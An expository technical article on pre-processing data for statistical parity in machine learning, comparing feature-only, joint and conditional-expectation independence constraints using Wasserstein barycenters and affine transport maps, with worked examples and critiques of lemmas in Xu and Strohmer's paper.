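# Fair data representations under statistical parity: requiring independence of the features, of features and target together, or of the conditional expectation

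## The data holder's problem and the three constraints

A fair data representation is a transformed copy of a dataset. The data holder releases it in place of the original so that models trained on it do not reproduce differences between groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. Algorithmic fairness, the part of machine learning that studies discrimination by automated decisions, has three families of methods. Pre-processing methods, which include fair data representations, change the data before anyone trains a model. In-processing methods alter the training, and post-processing methods correct the predictions of a finished model.

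For each person in the dataset, the data holder has a sensitive attribute Z, features X (the inputs a model uses) and a target Y (the quantity it learns to predict). The holder releases a representation X̃ and Ỹ instead of X and Y, and must decide which parts of it have to be independent of Z. Xu and Strohmer (2023), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, set out three possible requirements: independence of the released features alone, of the released features and target together, or of the released features and the average target that a well-trained model would predict from them. The Pareto frontier is the set of best attainable trade-offs between accurate predictions and equal ones.

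### The holder, the users and the people in the data

Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, describe a company that collects data about its customers. Several of its teams want to train models on the data, and the leadership has to make sure that none of the resulting decisions discriminates. It could let each team use the raw data and then audit every model, but this soon becomes too complex and expensive. Alternatively, it could act as a regulator that sets the fairness criterion, appoint one team to transform the data, and let the others train whatever models they like on the result. Responsibility for fairness then moves from many users, whom the company may have no reason to trust, to one producer it trusts.

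*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an early and influential paper in the field, makes the same division between a trusted data owner and a "vendor" who wants to classify people. In its example, an advertising network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, and a credit card company used the segments to decide which card to offer. The people being classified are the third party, who bear the consequences of the predictions but choose neither the transformation nor the model.

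The data holder's task is hard because the holder knows little about the users. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) notes that a data controller cannot anticipate which algorithms others will run on the data. The controller also cannot always know what other data those users have. An attribute-blind model receives X̃ but not Z when it makes a prediction, while an attribute-aware model receives both, perhaps because the user keeps its own record of each customer's sex. A release that forces equal predictions across groups from every attribute-blind model can fail completely with an attribute-aware one. This accounts for most of the difference between the three constraints.

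### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The obvious transformation, dropping the column Z and releasing the rest, fails because other features carry the same information. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with the protected attribute, such as the name on a résumé or, in combination, the pages in a person's browsing history. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) describes a recruiting model that favoured men because most of its training data came from men. Removing explicit markers of gender did not remove the bias, since features such as attendance at an all-women college remained.

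In the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that fairness researchers often use, the "Relationship" column is a plain proxy for sex. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, found that the value "Husband" marks men and "Wife" marks women. Inferring sex can also improve a model's income predictions, because 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data earn more than $50,000, according to Ceccon and colleagues.

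A holder might then try to find and delete the proxies too. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, shows how checking correlations can miss some of them. In one of his synthetic datasets, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in one of ten slices of a feature's range. The correlation between that feature and group membership was 0.02, so a holder who checked only correlations would have kept the feature. Several features can also reveal the group jointly when none does so alone. Ceccon and colleagues therefore measure proxies together, by training a classifier to predict Z from all the other features. Their score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It equals 0.5 when the features reveal nothing about Z.

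Deleting a proxy also discards predictive information, since a proxy is often a useful predictor. Xu (2024), in *Fairness in Machine Learning via Optimal Transport*, observes that, in legal terms, excluding the sensitive variable ends disparate treatment (the direct use of the attribute in a decision) but leaves disparate impact (the unequal results of a rule that looks neutral).

### Statistical parity and independence

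The criterion that Xu and Strohmer adopt is statistical parity: predictions have the same distribution in every group. If Ŷ is the prediction, this means that Ŷ and Z are independent, written Ŷ ⊥ Z. In symbols, for any set A of predictions and any set B of values of the attribute,

P(Ŷ ∈ A and Z ∈ B) = P(Ŷ ∈ A) · P(Z ∈ B).

Someone who learns the prediction therefore learns nothing about the group, and vice versa. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition reduces to equal acceptance rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1). In Xu's example, a college admits the same share of applicants of each gender. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists several other names for the condition, including demographic parity, group fairness and equal acceptance rate.

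For numerical predictions, equal group averages are not enough. Two groups can have the same average credit score while one has a much wider spread, and a bank that lends only above a high cut-off will then accept a far larger share of the group with the wider spread. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) therefore requires P(Ŷ ≤ τ) to be equal across groups at every threshold τ, which is equivalent to requiring Ŷ to be independent of group membership.

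If X̃ is independent of Z, so is f(X̃) for every function f, because any event about f(X̃) is also an event about X̃. This property makes the whole approach possible, because a data holder who achieves X̃ ⊥ Z secures statistical parity for every attribute-blind model, including future ones.

Whether parity is the right goal is a separate question. Dwork and colleagues constructed cases in which parity holds and individuals still suffer blatant unfairness. A firm can fill its quota from one group carelessly, so that the people it selects do badly and appear to justify its prejudice. It can also satisfy parity for the group as a whole while seeking out the "wrong" members of that group. Xu and Strohmer reply that careless selection is also inaccurate, so a method that minimises prediction error subject to parity will choose well within each group. This answers the first complaint but, as they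 accept, not the second, because independence from Z guarantees nothing about subgroups that Z does not distinguish. They also advise against adopting any single definition of fairness without regard to the application, and offer their method to those who have already settled on statistical parity. Criteria that compare error rates between groups, such as equalized odds, lead to different transformations.

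### Squared error and the conditional expectation

The third constraint uses conditional expectation. E(Y | X) is a function of X that gives the average target among people with the same features. E(Y | X, Z) also depends on Z, and gives the average target among people who share both their features and their group.

These averages matter because of how most models learn. Squared-error loss is the average of (Y − f(X))², the squared gap between the target and the prediction. For any model f it splits into two parts:

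E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E(Y | X))²] + E[(E(Y | X) − f(X))²].

The first part is the scatter of individual targets around their conditional expectation, and no choice of f can reduce it. Training can therefore only shrink the second part, the distance between the model and the conditional expectation. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest may fit the data in very different ways, but with enough data and flexibility they all approach the conditional expectation.

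Classification models can also estimate the conditional expectation, E(Y | X). If Y is 1 for people who repay a loan and 0 for the rest, E(Y | X) is the probability of repayment given the features. Xu and Strohmer therefore count logistic regression among the models their method covers, although it is not trained to minimize squared error. The method does not cover models that predict something other than E(Y | X), such as the 90th percentile of the target.

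So the holder does not know f, but it knows which function a competent user's f will approximate and can shape that function through the data it releases.

### The three constraints

In the notation above, the three requirements are as follows.

- **Representation-only constraint:** X̃ ⊥ Z, with the target left as it was (Ỹ = Y).
- **Joint constraint:** (X̃, Ỹ) ⊥ Z.
- **Conditional-expectation constraint:** X̃ ⊥ Z and E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) ⊥ Z.

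Xu and Strohmer build their paper on the conditional-expectation constraint (condition 14) and discuss the other two in Remark 1.3. For attribute-blind models, X̃ ⊥ Z is enough, but an attribute-aware model can exploit a link between the target and Z even when the features are independent of Z. The data holder cannot require the trained model's output, f(X̃, Z), to be independent of Z, because it has never seen the model. Xu and Strohmer instead require independence from Z for E(Ỹ | X̃, Z), the function that attribute-aware models approximate. The better such a model fits the released data, the closer its predictions come to statistical parity, so a user who pursues accuracy also serves the holder's interest in fairness.

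They add that a badly fitting model is already severely unfair, so its dependence on Z matters less. This is the weaker half of their argument, because organisations do use inaccurate models, and how far such a model departs from parity depends on the size of its errors and whom they favour.

Xu and Strohmer call their choice a compromise. The representation-only constraint preserves more useful information but does not stop an attribute-aware model from exploiting the target. The joint constraint gives the most protection but sacrifices more accuracy. They recommend the joint constraint especially when the data holder does not know which columns a user will treat as features and which as the target, since independence of the whole table covers every such division. They also write that it guarantees parity for any supervised model, including poor ones that use Z. Under this constraint, Z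 adds nothing to the prediction of Ỹ, so using it does not improve a model trained on plentiful data. But a user who holds Z can still write it into a prediction by hand, and a model fitted to a small sample can pick up accidental differences between the groups.

Sometimes the data holder's circumstances determine which constraint it can impose. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) analyses an arrangement in which the producer cleans X and the user trains on the cleaned features with the original target. The producer need not have the target, since a user such as a lender may have its own records of who repaid. A producer without the target can impose the representation-only constraint but not the other two, which both involve Ỹ.

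*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) still uses this distinction, testing one version of its fairness method that aligns the groups' features and another that aligns features and target together. Xu and Strohmer have since worked with a lighter requirement. Their 2025 paper applies the condition only to the released object, which they compute from X and Z, and uses the target only to measure how much useful information survives.

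### The order of strength

The joint constraint implies the conditional-expectation constraint, which in turn implies the representation-only constraint.

Suppose first that (X̃, Ỹ) ⊥ Z. Then X̃ ⊥ Z, since X̃ is a function of the pair. Write p for a probability or a density. Independence allows z to be struck out of both terms of the fraction below:

p(y | x, z) = p(x, y | z) / p(x | z) = p(x, y) / p(x) = p(y | x).

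People with the same X̃ thus have the same distribution of Ỹ whichever group they belong to, and so the same average, which gives E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) = E(Ỹ | X̃). The right-hand side is a function of X̃ alone, so it is independent of Z because X̃ is, and the conditional-expectation constraint holds. That constraint in turn implies independence of the features, because X̃ ⊥ Z is one of its two conditions.

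Neither implication reverses. Suppose X̃ has the same distribution in both groups and Ỹ = X̃ + noise. The noise is normal with mean zero and independent of X̃, with standard deviation 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. Then E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) = X̃ in both groups, so the conditional-expectation constraint holds. The joint constraint fails because the targets vary more in group 1. For a record with X̃ = 0 and Ỹ = 6, the noise is six standard deviations from its mean in group 0 but only two in group 1, so the record almost certainly comes from group 1.

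The difference in noise does not affect the best prediction of Ỹ under squared error, but it can matter when a user changes the target. Suppose someone recodes the target as "Ỹ is above 2" and trains an attribute-aware classifier. For a person with X̃ = 0, the correct probability is then 2.3% in group 0 and 25% in group 1. The conditional-expectation constraint covers only the target that the holder released, not new targets that users derive from it.

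The conditional-expectation constraint is also looser than it may look because, as Xu and Strohmer specify, it requires only that the distribution of E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) agree across the groups. The function itself may differ. For example, let X̃ be standard normal in both groups, and set Ỹ = X̃ in group 0 and Ỹ = −X̃ in group 1. The conditional expectation then equals Ỹ, which is standard normal in both groups, so the constraint holds. But the two released columns reveal everyone's group, because their signs agree in group 0 and differ in group 1. Only the joint constraint guarantees both statistical parity of the predictions and secrecy of the attribute.

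Xu and Strohmer use an extreme case to show that the other converse fails: Y = kZ, where k is any nonzero number, so the target is a scaled copy of the sensitive attribute. Making the features independent of Z while leaving Y unchanged satisfies the representation-only constraint. With two equal groups coded 0 and 1, the best attribute-blind model predicts k/2 for everyone, which satisfies parity, but the best attribute-aware model predicts E(kZ | X̃, Z) = kZ, which reproduces the full group difference.

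### Transport maps and the barycenter

To make X̃ independent of Z, the holder must give the features the same distribution in every group. Many distributions would work. Setting X̃ = 0 for everyone is one option, but it leaves nothing to learn from, so the holder wants a shared distribution that changes the data as little as possible.

Each group has a transport map, a rule that moves its distribution onto the common one. Xu and Strohmer illustrate the idea with two groups of two people, whose values are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Matching low with low and high with high gives the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 3). Replacing both members of each pair with their average gives each group the values {1.5, 3.5}. Everyone moves by 0.5, so the average squared movement is 0.25. Matching low with high instead gives the pairs (1, 3) and (4, 2), with averages 2 and 3. This also makes the groups identical, but everyone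 moves by 1, so the average squared movement is four times as large.

The values {1.5, 3.5} form the Wasserstein barycenter of the two groups, the common distribution that all groups can reach with the least average squared movement. The name comes from the Wasserstein distance, whose square is the smallest average squared movement that turns one distribution into another. Written out, the barycenter is the distribution μ that minimises

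Σ P(Z = z) · W²(μ_z, μ),

where μ_z is the distribution in group z, W is the Wasserstein distance, and the sum runs over the groups. It is to distributions what the ordinary average is to points.

Both original groups have a mean of 2.5 but differ in spread, so shifting them up or down could not have made them equal. The barycenter's spread lies between theirs. People also keep their rank within their group, and for a single numerical feature this matching by rank is always the best one. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) used the barycenter this way to repair the features of two groups and gave an explicit formula for data on a line. With many features, rank has no obvious meaning and the maps are harder to compute.

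### The running example

This example compares the three constraints on one small artificial population. The population has two groups of equal size, Z = 0 and Z = 1, and one feature. N(m, v) denotes the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and e is noise from N(0, 1), independent of everything else.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature X | N(−1, 1) | N(1, 1) |
| Released feature X̃ | X + 1, which is N(0, 1) | X − 1, which is N(0, 1) |
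| Target Y | X̃ + e | 2 + 3X̃ + e |
| Mean and variance of Y | 0 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| E(Y given X̃ and Z) | X̃, which is N(0, 1) | 2 + 3X̃, which is N(2, 9) |

The groups differ in the average feature, in the average target, and in how steeply the target rises with the feature. The first difference is easy to remove by shifting each group's feature distribution by exactly 1 toward the other's. Both groups then have the distribution N(0, 1), which is the barycenter of the two original distributions. On the score that Ceccon and colleagues use for proxies, the original feature X predicts the group with an AUC of 0.92, and the shifted feature X̃ with an AUC of 0.5.

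If the holder merely deletes Z and releases X and Y, predictions can differ more between the groups than the targets do. In terms of the original feature, the average target is X + 1 in group 0 and 3X − 1 in group 1. A model given only X has to average the two lines, weighting each by the probability of that group at that value of X. At X = −1, the centre of group 0, the lines give 0 and −4. About 12% of the people at that value belong to group 1, so the best prediction is roughly −0.5, below the group 0 average of 0. Over the whole population, the best model without access to Z predicts −0.45 on average for group 0 and 2.45 for group 1. The gap between the groups therefore grows from 2.0 in the targets to 2.9 in the predictions.

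Now suppose the holder releases X̃ and leaves Y unchanged. The two groups are equally likely at every value of X̃, so the ideal attribute-blind model averages the two lines and predicts 1 + 2X̃. Its predictions follow N(1, 4) in both groups. A lender that approves everyone with a prediction above 3 therefore approves 16% of each group.

The pair (X̃, Y) satisfies the representation-only constraint but neither of the others, because the conditional expectation has a different mean and variance in each group (last row of the table). A lender with the same cut-off and an attribute-aware model would approve 0.1% of group 0 and 37% of group 1.

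## Making the features alone independent of the sensitive attribute

To satisfy the representation-only constraint, the data holder splits the rows by group and estimates the distribution of the features in each group. The holder then computes one common distribution from these estimates and moves each group's features onto it with a transport map. Finally, the holder merges the groups, drops the column Z and attaches each row's original Y. In the running example, the maps added 1 in group 0 and subtracted 1 in group 1, because the features differed only in their mean. Real features also differ between groups in spread, in shape and in how they vary together, so the holder needs more general maps.

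### One feature: matching ranks

With a single numerical feature, the holder can match people by rank. Let F_z(x) be the share of group z with a value of at most x. Let Q_z(u) be the reverse lookup, the value below which a share u of the group falls. If group z makes up a share p_z of the population, the reverse lookup for the barycenter is the weighted average

Q̄(u) = Σ p_z · Q_z(u),

and the transport map for group z is

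T_z(x) = Q̄(F_z(x)).

Suppose that three quarters of a lender's customers belong to group A and one quarter to group B. The 80th percentile of income is $50,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B. The weighted average is $45,000, so a customer at the 80th percentile of either group has an income of $45,000 in the released data.

The method works because ranks have the same distribution in every group. If the feature is continuous, 10% of each group has a rank below 0.1, 20% has a rank below 0.2, and so on. The released value is the same function of rank for everyone, so its distribution is also the same in every group.

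This argument fails when values are tied. If 40% of group A and 70% of group B report no capital gains, each group's map sends all its zeros to a single value, so the released data contains a block of identical values covering 40% of group A and another covering 70% of group B. The holder can avoid this by giving tied people random ranks within their block, so that the zeros in group A receive ranks spread evenly between 0 and 0.4.

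Feldman and colleagues introduced rank-based repair to the fairness literature with *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). Xu and Strohmer point out that such methods take a lot of computation and do not extend to several features at once.

A data holder could still repair each column separately, but this ignores the relations between columns. For example, two features could be jointly normal within each group and each follow N(0, 1) in both groups, but have a correlation of 0.8 in group 0 and −0.8 in group 1. Rank matching changes nothing, since each column already has the same distribution in both groups. But guessing group 0 when the two values have the same sign, and group 1 otherwise, is right about 80% of the time.

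### Many features: matching means and covariances

When there are many features, Xu and Strohmer use affine maps. These require only each group's mean m_z and covariance matrix S_z, which records each feature's variance and how each pair of features varies together.

The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the squared distance between their means plus the squared Wasserstein distance between the distributions after centring both at zero. The holder can therefore treat means and covariances separately. The common mean m is easy to find because it is the average of the group means weighted by group size, which is the mean of the whole population.

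The common covariance matrix S is the solution of

S = Σ p_z (S^½ S_z S^½)^½,

where M^½ is the matrix square root, the matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives M when multiplied by itself. Because S appears on both sides, the holder solves the equation by repetition, putting a guess for S into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. With one feature the equation has a simple solution: the common standard deviation is the weighted average of the groups' standard deviations.

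Once S is known, the map for each group has a closed form:

T_z = S_z^−½ (S_z^½ S S_z^½)^½ S_z^−½,

X̃ = T_z (X − m_z) + m.

The product T_z S_z T_z equals S, so every group ends up with the same covariance matrix. Other matrices would achieve this too, but T_z changes people's features the least on average.

In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, suppose the groups are of equal size. The solution then has two uncorrelated features, each with variance 0.8. Starting from a variance of 1, the repetition gives 0.894, 0.846, 0.823 and 0.811, roughly halving the remaining error each time. For a person with features (a, b), the maps are

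- group 0: (a, b) → (4a/3 − 2b/3, 4b/3 − 2a/3);
- group 1: (a, b) → (4a/3 + 2b/3, 4b/3 + 2a/3).

The maps move someone with the values (1, 1) to (0.67, 0.67) in group 0 and to (2, 2) in group 1, because they preserve how unusual each person is within their group. Two equal values are ordinary in group 0, where the features rise together, but unusual in group 1, where one tends to fall as the other rises. After the repair, the signs of the two values no longer help predict the group.

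The mean and covariance fully determine a normal distribution, so for normal features this procedure gives the true barycenter and full independence from Z. For other distributions it equalises only the means and covariances, and differences in shape can remain. Xu and Strohmer call the result a pseudo-barycenter. They compare it to linear regression, which is less exact than a flexible model but simpler, more robust and easier to interpret.

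Xu and Strohmer recommend affine maps for tabular data and more complicated maps for data such as images. Their 2025 paper on unlearning describes a general method that starts from a guess at the barycenter, computes a transport map from the guess to each group, averages the mapped points with weights proportional to group size, and uses the average as the next guess. It stops when the guess barely changes. The maps can be linear or come from neural networks. Computing a barycenter exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, and a data holder with complex data has to accept an estimate.

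### Algorithm 1 step by step

Xu and Strohmer give the affine method as Algorithm 1. It takes a table of features for each group and a tolerance ε.

1. Take the identity matrix or a random matrix as the first guess for S. Apply the equation for S repeatedly, with group sizes as weights, until the change between two guesses is no larger than ε. The measure of change is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
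2. Compute T_z for each group.
3. In each row, subtract the group mean, multiply by (1 − t)I + tT_z, and add the overall mean. Here I is the identity matrix, and t runs from 0 to 1 and controls the strength of the repair.
4. If some columns were binary, round them back to 0 and 1 at random.
5. If the release has to include the sensitive attribute, attach a weakened copy in which every value of Z has moved a fraction t of the way towards the average of Z.

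To make only the features independent of the sensitive attribute, the data holder runs this procedure on the features with t = 1 and leaves the target unchanged. The last two steps are optional.

Step 2 requires an invertible S_z. It fails if a column is constant within a group, if some columns determine another exactly, or if a group has no more members than there are features. The holder has to remove redundant columns first, and may have to merge very small groups or use fewer features.

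The formula in step 3 replaces the group mean with the overall mean whatever the value of t, so even t = 0 does not return the original data. In the running example, where the groups' features differ only in their means, t has no effect. A data holder who wants a partial repair can release (1 − t)X + tX̃, where X̃ is the output of the full repair (t = 1).

Step 5 offers little protection. If the attribute has two values, the weakened copy still identifies the group at every t below 1, because 0.49 and 0.51 distinguish the groups as well as 0 and 1 do. At t = 1, the column is constant and therefore useless.

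### Rounding binary columns

An affine map turns a column of zeros and ones into other numbers, which can reveal the group. Suppose a binary feature equals 1 for 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, and the groups are of equal size. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.5, so the common one is 0.45, and the common mean is 0.35. After the map, the column contains only 0.125 and 1.25 in group 0 and only −0.1 and 0.8 in group 1, so any single value identifies the group even though the means and variances agree.

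So the holder should not skip step 4 for a binary column. Xu and Strohmer turn each mapped value x into a probability and draw a 0 or a 1 accordingly. Their printed formula for this probability, which also appears in Xu's 2024 thesis, is x / (max − min), where max and min are the column's largest and smallest mapped values in that group. The formula gives 1.11 for the larger value in group 0 and −0.11 for the smaller value in group 1, neither of which is a probability.

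The usual way to rescale a column to the range from 0 to 1 is (x − min) / (max − min). If the holder applies this formula within each group, every original 0 becomes 0 again and every original 1 becomes 1 again, which undoes the repair. The holder should instead use the minimum and maximum over all groups, here −0.1 and 1.25.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ones before the repair | 20% | 50% |
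| Mapped value of an original 0 | 0.125 | −0.1 |
| Mapped value of an original 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Chance that an original 0 becomes 1 | 17% | 0% |
| Chance that an original 1 becomes 1 | 100% | 67% |
| Share of ones after rounding | 33% | 33% |

Both groups then have the same share of ones, which is all that independence requires of a single binary column. The drawback is random noise in individual records, since 17% of the zeros in group 0 become ones and a third of the ones in group 1 become zeros.

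### The guarantee for attribute-blind models

The repair secures parity for attribute-blind models because f(X̃) inherits its independence from X̃. In symbols, for any sets A and B, with f⁻¹(A) for the feature values whose prediction falls in A,

P(f(X̃) ∈ A and Z ∈ B) = P(X̃ ∈ f⁻¹(A) and Z ∈ B)

= P(X̃ ∈ f⁻¹(A)) · P(Z ∈ B)

= P(f(X̃) ∈ A) · P(Z ∈ B).

The middle step uses the independence of X̃ and Z.

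In practice f is learned from the training data, so it depends on that data, including the targets. The proof still holds when the user applies the model to a new person, provided that person is drawn from the same population independently of the training data and the holder transforms their features with the same maps. By then f is fixed, and the proof holds for any fixed function.

The guarantee therefore holds for any training method and any labels. Even if a user labeled everyone in the training data by group, intending to discriminate, the resulting model would give new people in both groups the same distribution of predictions, because X̃ has the same distribution in each.

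The guarantee weakens gradually if the independence is only approximate. Xu and Strohmer measure the remaining dependence by the mutual information I between the released data and Z, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Their bounds imply that, for any attribute-blind model, the acceptance rate in group z differs from the overall rate by at most √(I / (2p_z)), where p_z is the group's share of the population. The bound is therefore looser for smaller groups. With I = 0.005 (in natural-logarithm units), it is 7 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 16 points for one that makes up a tenth.

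All this assumes that the model receives only X̃. If the user adds a column from its own records, such as a postcode, the model becomes a function of X̃ and the postcode, and the proof no longer applies. The holder also has to know a new person's group to choose the right map.

### What the untouched target gives away

The holder has left the link between the target and the group in place. In the running example, a well-trained attribute-aware model predicts X̃ in group 0 and 2 + 3X̃ in group 1, so its predictions follow N(0, 1) in group 0 and N(2, 9) in group 1. At X̃ = 2, it predicts 2 for someone in group 0 and 8 for someone in group 1. Its predictions are higher for group 1 than for group 0 when X̃ is above −1, which holds for 84% of people, and lower when X̃ is below −1.

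The repair does not constrain an attribute-aware model, which can still make exactly the predictions it would have made from the raw data. The holder's maps are reversible, so X̃ and Z together determine the original X.

Anyone who sees the features and target together can also infer group membership from the released rows. At X̃ = 2, the target is near 2 in group 0 and near 8 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Someone who assigns each such row to the group with the nearer value is wrong about once in 740 cases. At X̃ = −1, the target gives no information about group membership because the two groups have the same average. Over the whole population, the best guess from X̃ and Y is right 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the best guess from the original feature X alone.

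An attribute-blind model can violate parity too, if the user applies it to the people it was trained on. For example, a nearest-neighbour model predicts a person's target, Y, by copying that of the most similar person in the training data. Anyone already in the training data is their own nearest neighbour, so the model returns their own Y. With the lender's cut-off of 3, it approves 1.7% of group 0 and 38% of group 1 in the training data, but the same share of both groups among new people.

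The proof does not cover the training rows because the model contains each person's own target. The gap between the group averages shrinks as the model relies less on single rows. If the model averages the ten nearest targets, each training row's own target has a weight of one tenth in its prediction, and the gap falls from 2 to 0.2. A lender scoring its existing customers can remove the gap by scoring each one with a model trained on the others.

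### No single most informative representation

Many representations satisfy X̃ ⊥ Z, and the holder would like the one that preserves the most information for predicting the target. Xu and Strohmer state in Lemma 5.2 that every representation that is independent of Z and made by applying one function to X in each group is a function of the barycenter representation X̄. If so, the holder could release X̄ without knowing the target, since no other such representation could support better predictions.

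A small example contradicts this. Let X follow N(0, 1), and let Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of X. X already has the same distribution in both groups, so the barycenter maps change nothing and X̄ = X. The product ZX keeps X in one group and reverses its sign in the other. Because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero, ZX follows N(0, 1) in both groups and is independent of Z. It is also an allowed representation, because it applies one function per group. But ZX is not a function of X, because when X = 1.5, ZX is 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability.

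The error is in the last part of the proof, in Appendix C.3. Xu and Strohmer correctly describe an event about the alternative representation as a set of pairs (X̄, Z). They then wrongly infer from independence that the set places the same condition on X̄ in every group. In the example, the event that ZX is positive means X > 0 in the group with Z = 1 and X < 0 in the other group. Both conditions have probability one half, which is all that independence requires. But the conditions are different, so someone who knows only X cannot tell whether the event has occurred.

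The difference affects prediction. Suppose the target is Y = ZX. From the barycenter representation X, the best attribute-blind prediction is 0 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 1. Predicting from ZX gives an error of 0, and the predictions satisfy parity. Xu and Strohmer's characterisation of the optimal representation in Lemma 5.3 relies on Lemma 5.2, so it also fails here.

The holder also cannot find another representation that contains both X and ZX, because anyone who had both could divide one by the other and recover Z. Users need X to predict the target Y = X but ZX to predict the target Y = ZX, so the best independent representation depends on what users will predict.

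Xu repeats the lemma and its proof in his thesis. In their 2025 paper, Xu and Strohmer state a narrower result, that every allowed representation is a function of X̄ and Z together. The example does not contradict this result, which holds because X̄ and Z determine X. The result shows that an attribute-aware user loses nothing by using the barycenter, but it does not show that the barycenter is the best choice for an attribute-blind user.

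For features that are not normal, Xu and Strohmer argue from variance instead. They state in Lemma 5.7 that the pseudo-barycenter has the largest variance of all allowed representations whose means and covariances agree across groups. This cannot be right as stated either, because multiplying every released value by ten keeps the means and covariances equal across groups and makes the variance a hundred times larger, without adding any information.

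The barycenter still often predicts well, but it does badly when the target rises with a feature in one group and falls with it in another. In the running example, the target rises with the feature in both groups, with slopes of 1 and 3, and the attribute-blind model averages them to 2. If the slope in group 1 were −3 instead, the average would be −1, a weaker relation. A holder that has the target can check for this by fitting a separate line in each group before choosing the maps.

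## Making features and target jointly independent of the sensitive attribute

If the data holder releases the target unchanged, a model that uses the sensitive attribute can reproduce the group differences, and anyone who sees the rows can often guess people's groups. The joint constraint, (X̃, Ỹ) ⊥ Z, also removes the link between the target and the group.

A data holder needs this constraint when it does not know which columns users will treat as features and which as the target. One user of a public table might predict income from working hours, and another might predict working hours from income. In the running example, suppose the holder releases X̃ with the original Y, and a user predicts X̃ from Y. The model's input, Y, then averages 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so its predictions depend on the group even if it never receives Z. A holder may also choose the joint constraint because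 it fears that someone will use the released rows to infer Z.

If the prediction task is known, the constraint may be stricter than necessary. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, measure dependence by the highest correlation between any function of the data and any function of the attribute. This maximum is never larger for a single prediction u(X̃) than for X̃ as a whole. A data holder who cares about only one prediction can therefore leave some dependence in the rest of the data, which may preserve more useful information.

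### What the guarantee covers

Let U be any source of randomness that is independent of the released data and of Z, such as the random starting point of a neural network. If (X̃, Ỹ) ⊥ Z, then for every function g,

g(X̃, Ỹ, U) ⊥ Z.

The earlier proof for f(X̃) also applies here, with the features and target together in place of the features alone. If the rows are independent of each other and the holder fixed the maps in advance, the result extends from single rows to the whole table. Anything a user computes from the table alone is then independent of the rows' group memberships. For example, if a user clusters the rows, each cluster contains the groups in their population proportions, apart from chance. The result also holds for any target the user chooses, including one derived from several columns.

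Joint independence also covers models that memorise labels. A nearest-neighbour model that returns the released targets of the people in its training data approves the same share of both groups, because those targets have the same distribution in each group.

The guarantee does not extend to users with other information about the same people. In the running example, X̃ − X is 1 for everyone in group 0 and −1 for everyone in group 1, so a user who can match a released row to the original record learns the group. The order of the rows can also reveal the groups, so a holder who transforms the groups one after the other should shuffle the table before releasing it.

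### Models that use the attribute

Xu and Strohmer's broader claim, that the constraint guarantees parity even for poor models that use Z, fails for the model f(X̃, Z) = Z. Its predictions depend only on Z, so changing X̃ and Ỹ cannot make them equal across the groups.

A narrower claim is true. Under the joint constraint, p(y | x, z) = p(y | x), so the expected loss of predicting a for someone with features x in group z is

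∫ loss(y, a) · p(y | x) dy.

The group does not appear in this expression, so the best prediction for a person in one group is also the best for a person with the same X̃ in the other, and adding Z to a model's inputs does not improve its best predictions. This holds for every loss function, including those used to estimate the 90th percentile of the target, which the conditional-expectation constraint does not cover.

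An optimal predictor can still depend on Z when several predictors are equally good. Suppose Ỹ is a fair coin toss, independent of X̃ and Z. Every classifier is then right half the time, including f = Z. Squared error avoids this problem because its best prediction is unique, in this case 0.5 for everyone.

Small samples create accidental differences too. In the version of the running example constructed next, a user might draw 100 rows at random from a large release and fit a linear model to them, with Z as an extra input. The estimated gap between the groups would typically be about 0.23, although the true gap is zero. With 10,000 rows, the estimate would typically be about 0.02.

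### Transporting features and target as one vector

The most direct construction treats the target as one more column. The holder stacks X and Y into a single vector and applies the affine maps of the previous section to it. In the running example, the covariance matrices of (X, Y) are [[1, 1], [1, 2]] in group 0 and [[1, 3], [3, 10]] in group 1. After centring, the optimal map from group 0 to group 1 multiplies the vector by approximately

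[[0.56, 0.37], [0.37, 2.04]].

The groups are of equal size, so the barycenter lies halfway along this movement. Write x for a person's feature minus the group average, which is X + 1 in group 0 and X − 1 in group 1. The maps to the barycenter are then

- group 0: X̃ = 0.78x + 0.19Y and Ỹ = 1 + 0.19x + 1.52Y;
- group 1: X̃ = 1.52x − 0.19(Y − 2) and Ỹ = 1 − 0.19x + 0.78(Y − 2).

In both groups, X̃ now has mean 0 and variance 0.96, Ỹ has mean 1 and variance 5.23, and their correlation is 0.86. Because the data are normal, these numbers determine the whole joint distribution, so the constraint holds exactly. The best prediction of Ỹ is 1 + 2X̃ in both groups, and knowing Z does not improve it. For data that are not normal, the holder can apply the more general barycenter algorithm in Xu and Strohmer's 2025 paper to the stacked table.

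The drawback is that X̃ depends on Y. For example, two people in group 0 who both have x = 1, but whose targets are 1 and 3, have released features of 0.96 and 1.34, respectively. The lender cannot apply the map to a new loan applicant because it does not know Y, which is what it wants to predict.

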